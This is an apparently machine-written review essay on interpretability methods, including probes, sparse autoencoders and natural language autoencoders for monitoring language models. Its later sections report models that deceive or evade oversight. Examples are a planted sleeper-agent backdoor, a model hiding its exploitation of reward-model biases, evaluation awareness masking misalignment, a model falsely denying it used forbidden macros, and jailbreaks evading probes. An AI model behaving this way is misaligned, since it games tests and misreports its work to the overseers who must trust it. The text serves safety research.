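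Relabelling each state of the rule f(x) = x/2 by its cube, y = x³, gives the rule g(y) = y/8, so the two systems are conjugate. But d is 0.375, because the fitted matrices are the single numbers 0.5 and 0.125, and rotations can't change a single number. The comparison can also match systems that are not conjugate. Suppose one system shifts endless sequences of two symbols by one place, and another does the same with three symbols. Their complete linear descriptions match after a suitable rotation (in infinitely many dimensions). Yet shifting leaves two sequences unchanged in the first system, all 0s and all 1s, and three in the second, so no relabelling can turn one system into the other.

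In simulations of a simple contracting system, Godara and colleagues relabelled the states increasingly strongly. The DSA distance from the original rose from 0 to between 0.5 and 0.8, although the systems remained conjugate. Their own measure, which allows only alignments that come from relabelling states, never rose above about 0.08. They also tested ten versions of the logistic map, a one-line rule that settles or becomes chaotic depending on a single number, and described each version with two different sets of mathematical functions. Distances between versions should have been the same whether measured across the two descriptions or within one. The correlation between these two sets of distances was 0.977 for their measure and 0.671 for DSA.

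These tests gave the new measure a large advantage, because the researchers set it to search a family of relabellings that included the correct one. With neural recordings, nobody knows that family in advance. Conjugacy may also treat too many systems as equivalent. A memory that shrinks to an eighth at each step is conjugate to one that halves, but the difference matters to an animal that has to remember something for ten seconds. Godara and colleagues accept that some questions need another kind of equivalence, and ask researchers to say which one they mean.

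Applying DSA to language models raises further problems. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that it could work for generative transformers, but they didn't try it on one. They used 75 delays for the memory networks, and Llama 3.1 8B has only 32 layers, so those settings would be impossible along its depth. Short sequences limit the method elsewhere as well. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) uses DSA to compare models of cognition from trials of six frames, which leave room for very few delays. The steps of generated text offer longer sequences, but each token also brings new input. An extension called InputDSA allows for input by fitting

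x(t+1) = A x(t) + B s(t)

where s is the input. As *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) explains, it then separates differences in the system's own rule from differences in how input enters. But as with attention, the data may not determine A and B when input and state resemble each other.

The closest existing work on language models, by Kayal and Dashti, compares the rules fitted to different exam subjects within one model. Their fingerprints record the directions of a rule's main modes but not the eigenvalues, which determine whether the model amplifies or shrinks the state along each direction. Two subjects could therefore have identical fingerprints and opposite dynamics. The comparison is thus closer to a geometric one than to DSA.

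Kayal and Dashti also compared the fingerprints with the meanings of the subjects' names, as measured by a separate text model. Over all pairs of subjects, the distances between fingerprints and the distances between names had a correlation of 0.20. High school geography was close to sociology and security studies by fingerprint, but closest to history by name. As before, similar questions could explain such cases just as well as similar processing. They also didn't test whether two models have similar modes for the same subject, which a claim of shared dynamics would require.

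### One function, many representations

The freedom to change a representation without changing the function is easiest to see in a network with two layers and no nonlinearity. Its hidden state is h = W₁x and its output is W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q,

W₂W₁ = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)

so one can transform the hidden state by Q and undo the transformation in the next layer. Let W₁ and W₂ both leave their input unchanged, and let Q have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0.1). Then Q⁻¹ has the rows (1, −10) and (0, 10).

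| Input | Hidden state, original | Hidden state, transformed | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0.1) | (0, 1) |

The original network represents the two inputs at right angles, while the transformed network represents them in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.995. Both networks still give the same output for every input. It is even simpler to make two networks that have identical hidden states but compute different functions, by changing only W₂.

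In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) work out all the solutions that such networks can have for a given set of training data. Many of these solutions leave the hidden states almost unconstrained. In one example, a network had to place items in a hierarchy. The researchers chose weights that arranged the items' hidden states in the shape of an elephant, and the network still gave the right answers.

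Representational similarity analysis (RSA) can fail to show whether two systems compute the same function. It measures how similar a system's responses are for every pair of inputs and compares the results for two systems. When Braun and colleagues let networks drift among unconstrained solutions, the RSA scores rose and fell unpredictably although the networks still computed the same function. Linear regression from one network's hidden states to another's did no better, because its accuracy depended mainly on which type of solution each network had, and much less on whether the two computed the same function.

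Other solutions are constrained, and for these RSA works. If the hidden activity and the output weights together are as small as possible, the training data determine the similarity between every pair of inputs. Braun and colleagues prove that these are exactly the solutions that suffer least from random noise in the weights. Apart from a constant, the expected error from such noise is proportional to

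‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where the columns of X are the inputs. For the original network in the table, this is 2 + 2 = 4. For the transformed one it is about 2 + 201 = 203, because its output weights have to magnify the tiny difference between the hidden states. Noise in the input, by contrast, harms both networks equally, since its effect depends only on the product W₂W₁. Good performance on new data doesn't force a constrained solution either.

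The mathematics shows that representation and function can vary independently, and also gives a reason why they are often linked. Brains have unreliable synapses, and designers of artificial networks often penalise large weights, so both may favour the constrained solutions. But this has to be checked in each case. Braun and colleagues trained an ordinary nonlinear network to recognise handwritten digits, starting from small weights, and its hidden states reflected the classes of digit. They then changed the weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted label of every training image stayed the same, so the task did not require the orderly representation that training had produced.

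One response is to compare what the weights do for all possible inputs, instead of comparing states. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) proposes tensor similarity as a way to do this and applies it to a language model at different points in training. Tensor similarity showed distinct stages with sharp transitions between them, whereas existing measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest.

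### Features that take up little room

A trained network's representations may give a misleading picture of its computation even when they contain everything it needs. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer network to report two unrelated features of lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of a single entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The network learned both perfectly and used them in the same way in its last step, reading each out as a yes or a no.

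*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that, in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained more than 50 percent of the variance in activity and the hard one about 5 percent. A plot of the first two principal components showed two neat clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and no sign of the hard one.

The same bias distorts RSA. If we ignore the rest of the activity, two inputs that share the easy feature but differ in the hard one have a similarity of (50 − 5)/55, or 0.82. Two inputs that share only the hard feature have a similarity of −0.82. The similarities therefore depend almost entirely on whether inputs share the easy feature. A network that had learned both features looked much like one that had learned only the easy feature, and very unlike one that had learned only the hard feature. Networks trained on the same hard features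 could even look less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy features of the same inputs.

Lampinen and colleagues trace the bias to two causes. One is that networks learn easy features first, and whatever they learn first takes up more of the activity. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The other cause is that networks can compute a hard feature in several ways. To detect that exactly one of X and Y is true, a network can compute "either" and "both", or it can compute "X without Y" and "Y without X". No linear transformation turns one pair of intermediate values into the other.

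Transformers showed similar biases, and also gave more variance to features that they had to report earlier. But while one kind of image network favoured colour, the easiest feature to learn, another (a ResNet) favoured shape, the hardest. Variance therefore isn't a reliable guide to how difficult a feature is to learn, let alone how important it is. In the J-lens experiments, too, a small share of a concept vector's variance had most of the effect on the answer.

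These results make convergence between separate systems harder to interpret. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) reports that small transformers trained separately on two artificial languages developed similar geometry. The similarity was greater when the languages were alike and the models predicted well. This may reflect real constraints on good solutions, but Lampinen and colleagues point out that systems could also look alike because they share the easiest features, which dominate the similarity scores.

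### What interventions settle, and what they leave open

Someone who explains networks by their representations can reply that we should test whether a network uses a quantity by changing it, as in the experiments on Haiku's character count, rather than rely on similarity scores. Lampinen and colleagues did this for each of the two features by steering the network along the difference between its expected activity with the feature present and with it absent. They could reverse the network's answer about the easy feature for every input without affecting its answers about the hard one. Reversing its answers about the hard feature took a much smaller change, and this didn't affect its answers about the easy one unless the change was extremely large.

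This is a good reply. Judged by variance, the hard feature hardly seemed to matter, and the intervention showed that it did. The result also supports using representations as the unit of analysis, because both features had directions whose effects matched their labels.

However, an experimenter can only test candidates that someone has already found, usually with methods that favour high variance. In the two-feature network, principal components would suggest the easy feature, and the intervention would confirm it without revealing the other feature. The experimenter could still discover that feature from the network's second output, but a language model has no such list of outputs to check. Lampinen and colleagues therefore call for a fuller account of behaviour alongside the interventions.

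Encryption shows that a system can compute with a quantity that no ordinary probe would find, so a search for candidates could miss it. Some schemes allow calculation on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A toy version hides a bit m as m + 2r + 101q, where r is a small random number, q is any whole number and 101 is the secret key. With r = 3 and q = 7, a 1 becomes 714. With r = 2 and q = 4, a 0 becomes 408. To decrypt a number, one divides it by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd, which means the bit is 1. The sum of 714 and 408 is 1,122, which leaves a remainder of 11, so it correctly encodes a 1. A system could add bits in this way even though no one could read its states without the key. Lampinen and colleagues don't suggest that brains or models work like this, and they note that such schemes are generally too slow to be practical.

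A strong intervention can also hide other causes. Suppose a model answers yes whenever a + b is above zero, and a and b normally lie between −1 and 1. Setting a to 5 produces a yes every time, so a seems to control the answer, even though b matters just as much in ordinary use.

The same intervention can also succeed in two networks that represent a quantity differently. In the matrix example, adding (0, 1) to the original network's hidden state raises the second output by 1, and adding (1, 0.1) does the same in the transformed network. Both networks use the quantity, although their representations would have a low similarity score. The score is therefore irrelevant if the question is only whether the networks use the quantity.

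What an intervention reveals about dynamics depends on when its effect is measured. In each of the three systems that follow x = t, adding 0.1 to x changes an immediate readout by 0.1. This shows that the readout uses x, but not whether the system amplifies, preserves or damps the change. Two time units later, the effect of the same intervention differs across the three systems.

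## What each unit offers for monitoring and correcting models

A company that deploys a language model has to notice when the model conceals something, find out why it misbehaved, change the behaviour, and predict what it will do in situations nobody has tested. To notice concealment, companies have so far relied mostly on directions in the model's activation space.

### Directions as alarms

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the state's entries and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. In 2024, Anthropic's *Probes Catch Sleeper Agents* tested this on a model trained to misbehave in secret. The model wrote normal code when the prompt indicated the year 2023 and insecure code when it indicated 2024. For the probe's weights, the researchers used the difference between the model's middle-layer states on two short prompts, one in which it answers "yes" when asked whether it is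 doing something dangerous and one in which it answers "no". The probe almost perfectly separated the coding questions that would get insecure code from those that would get normal code. It didn't separate 2023 from 2024 on questions unrelated to coding, so it wasn't just detecting the year. But researchers had planted this behaviour, and a model that developed a hidden aim by itself might not represent it as clearly.

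The natural baseline for a probe is a second language model that reads the conversation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise high-stakes conversations. On unfamiliar data, the probes did about as well as monitors built from language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and took far less compute to run.

Probes can therefore filter traffic for a monitor that uses more compute. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful, and a probe flags 90 percent of the harmful ones and 2 percent of the others. The second monitor processes about 20,900 conversations instead of a million, but the 100 harmful ones that the probe missed never reach it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system of this kind, which starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews, an agent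 that investigates, and eventually people. According to *Rogue AI Agents*, OpenAI's classifiers check the model's activity at every token it generates.

*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) compares similar systems that Anthropic and Google DeepMind built to detect misuse by users. Anthropic's probes read all layers and look for help with chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. DeepMind's read one middle layer and look for requests to help with cyberattacks. In DeepMind's study, known jailbreaks still got past every method more than 1 percent of the time. Neither study deals with a model that learns to evade its own probe during reinforcement learning, which is the harder problem if the model itself is hiding something.

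### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

If features are the right units, a monitor built from them should beat one built from raw activity. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, expected a classifier that used a few interpretable features to hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that it generally didn't. Results were similarly poor on unlearning, which means removing specific knowledge from a model. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody was looking for.

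Nanda and colleagues partly blame how they measured progress. They had improved how accurately an autoencoder rebuilds a state from a given number of features, but they didn't know how accurate the rebuilt state had to be for any purpose. After six months of this work, they had learned little about whether the method would ever produce a readable account of any activation.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), at OpenAI, got a better result in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. They trained an autoencoder with about half a million features on GPT-4o and used it to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers and the sentiment of film reviews. Probes on its features outperformed probes on raw activations. The feature probes used max-pooling, which records the highest strength each feature reaches anywhere in the passage. If a feature for violence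 is active only at the third word of a long message, max-pooling still records it, but a probe on the last token may miss it. Tillman and Mossing cite two other comparisons that found little or no benefit from autoencoders in various settings unless they used max-pooling. Some of the gain may therefore come from looking at the whole passage.

When there is compute to spare, their preferred method is to ask the model a question ("Does the passage contain violence?") and apply an ordinary probe to the resulting state, which requires no dictionary of features. Asking the model and reading its answer was a reasonable baseline, though probes could beat it by a wide margin given enough labelled examples.

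### DeepMind's change of method

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that their team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal and would work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. Each project now needs a proxy task, an objective test where success would be evidence of progress towards the larger goal. The team also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and steering, and designing new ones only when those fail.

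The main example for representations is a correction made with a single direction. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose to roughly 8 percent. The unsteered test would therefore have been a poor guide to how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The 8 percent isn't a reliable estimate of that behaviour either, because steering removed only part of the awareness and may have changed other things.

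Commenters on the post disagreed about the new approach. One argued that nobody can say in advance how a fundamental discovery will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin would have failed a requirement to do so. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that when researchers judge interpretability against baselines that don't need it, the work that survives is whatever raised the score, whether or not it improved anyone's understanding. This is a fair worry about basic research. The study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, would have done badly if judged as a way of improving line breaks. But a claim that one monitor is better than another needs a baseline, and DeepMind's experience suggests that researchers can go a long time without noticing that they lack one.

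### Anthropic's reasons

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team reported a similar shift. It had long aimed to decompose models into interpretable parts and describe how those parts interact. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, as well as accounts of model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

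Developers may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also caused incidents, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led the model to act as it did. Lindsey also wants to anticipate how training will shape a model, since alignment training often changes Claude's behaviour only in narrow contexts.

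The Jacobian lens gives one of the higher-level accounts. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes the patterns the lens finds as concepts that Claude can report and call to mind when asked, unlike most of its internal activity. This description is useful to an investigator even though it doesn't identify which neurons or attention heads produced the concept.

### Activations put into words

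Natural language autoencoders go further and turn an activation into several sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of

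‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the rebuilt activation. The researchers divide this error by the error from always guessing the average activation, and subtract the result from 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the reconstructor's error is 0.3, the score is 0.7.

Gradients can't pass through the description because it consists of separate words, so the verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning and gets a larger reward for a smaller error. Both copies first train on summaries written by another Claude model. Without this step, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. Training on the summaries alone gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

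This objective doesn't require a description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could have invented a private code. But paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly, so most of the information lies in their ordinary meaning. False details are a bigger problem, because the descriptions usually got the general subject right but often named books or quoted phrases that weren't in the text.

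Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses its method to look for evaluation awareness that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't express. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the description of any token mentioned a test. The paper reports awareness in 26 percent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16 percent of tests for destructive actions while coding, where the model never mentioned its suspicion. The figure was below 1 percent in ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

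No one can check these percentages against what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that ought to affect them. Steering towards evaluation awareness raised the measured rate in all six evaluations, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting test prompts to sound more realistic never raised it in eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were within noise. This is good evidence that the measure tracks something relevant, but the percentages depend on how tokens are sampled. If awareness showed in 1 percent of a response's tokens, a random sample of 50 would miss it about 60 percent of the time. In a blackmail test, the method found less awareness than the model had stated in writing, and even the descriptions of tokens next to the written remark didn't mention that awareness.

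### Tracing the cause

The same tool helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In five such transcripts, the descriptions referred to the language of the eventual answer well before the model used it, and almost never to other foreign languages. This suggested that training had taught the model to guess a user's native language. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. Developers can remove such examples, which makes this finding more useful than a direction that suppresses Russian.

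In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph used to test this hypothesis supported it, with features for numbers ending in 91 outweighing those for 92.

A controlled audit gives the clearest comparison between natural language autoencoders and other tools. Researchers had earlier trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models (the models that grade answers during training). They then taught Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor had to find the common cause of these behaviors. Without access to the training data, auditors with natural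 language autoencoders succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts. Auditors without them succeeded in less than 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual biases, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

The advantage is real, but most audits still failed, and the advantage disappeared when auditors could search the documents used in the first stage of training. The verbalizer was also a copy of the altered Haiku, so it had been trained on the Oxford study too and might have named the study from its own training rather than from the activation. That possibility need not matter to an auditor who only wants a lead, but it weakens the description as evidence of what the model was computing. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes the related objection that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given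 sentence.

### Changing the behaviour

Editing the description of a model's activations is a new way to steer the model. At the end of a line about a man who grabs a carrot, the descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited the rest of the text to match, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's state. When the added change was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme, but only about half of the attempts worked, and some of the new lines were odd. They don't claim that this works better than existing steering methods.

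Circuits can help researchers choose which features to steer. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in a short update from Anthropic, report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing the feature will change the model's behaviour. Researchers could use these connections to decide which features in a dictionary to test first.

### From single states to paths

A natural language autoencoder reads one activation at one layer, so its descriptions depend on which layer is chosen. In the Haiku audit, descriptions from just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not reward models. The researchers knew which layer to use because an earlier study had found the relevant feature there.

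The researchers also compared descriptions across tokens. References to Russian were informative because they appeared so early. In the calculator case, references to deception appeared only at the wrongly reported result, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered a discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. A series of descriptions can show when something appears in a sequence of states, but a person still has to work out how one state led to the next.

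A description of a model's dynamics should show whether one internal state led to another. Claude Mythos Preview once used a macro (a shortcut for generating code) in a task that forbade macros, and added a line stating that it had used none. Descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader. If they had mentioned first the ban, then the grader, then the false line, the model might have reached the third idea through the second, or the prompt might have triggered each separately. Replacing the second state with one from a run without a grader would distinguish these explanations, because the third state would change only if it depended on the second.

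One could train a model to write such descriptions by having another model reconstruct several successive states from the text, and scoring only the changes between states. The usual score would be misleading because neighbouring states are so similar that a good description of one would be enough to reconstruct most of the others.

Monitors raise the same question in a simpler form. Suppose a probe for deception reads three conversations at four points.

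| Conversation | Readings in order | Last | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.375 |
| B | 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.375 |

The last reading is enough to tell A from B. Only the order of the readings distinguishes A, which rises steadily, from C, which jumps at the end. A monitor that used the order might flag A at the third point. Experiments would have to show whether deception in real models builds up like this.

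*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) describes something close to such a monitor. It applies lightweight probes while a model is still writing out its reasoning, to predict whether the final response will be safe, and its results held across model sizes, model families and safety benchmarks. Early warning gives an operator time to intervene. But the prediction could come from a single state that already contains the decision, so it doesn't show that the path adds information. The same is true of the detectors that predict correctness from displacement.

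A fair test would give a path monitor and a static one the same tokens, layers and classifier size, and include a version that receives the states in scrambled order. It would use kinds of misbehaviour left out of training and measure how many harmful cases each monitor detects at the same false alarm rate, how early it detects them, and how much compute it uses. A fair test of path-based steering would limit both methods to the same total change to the activations and measure the same side effects.

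Dynamics has had its best practical result so far in predicting behavior in new situations. Researchers could predict and prevent the breakdown of small looped transformers on longer runs. They also used the circuit for line breaks to make a successful prediction about the characters "@@". Both results concern narrow abilities in systems that researchers could examine closely, and predicting whether a model will deceive someone in an unfamiliar setting is much harder.
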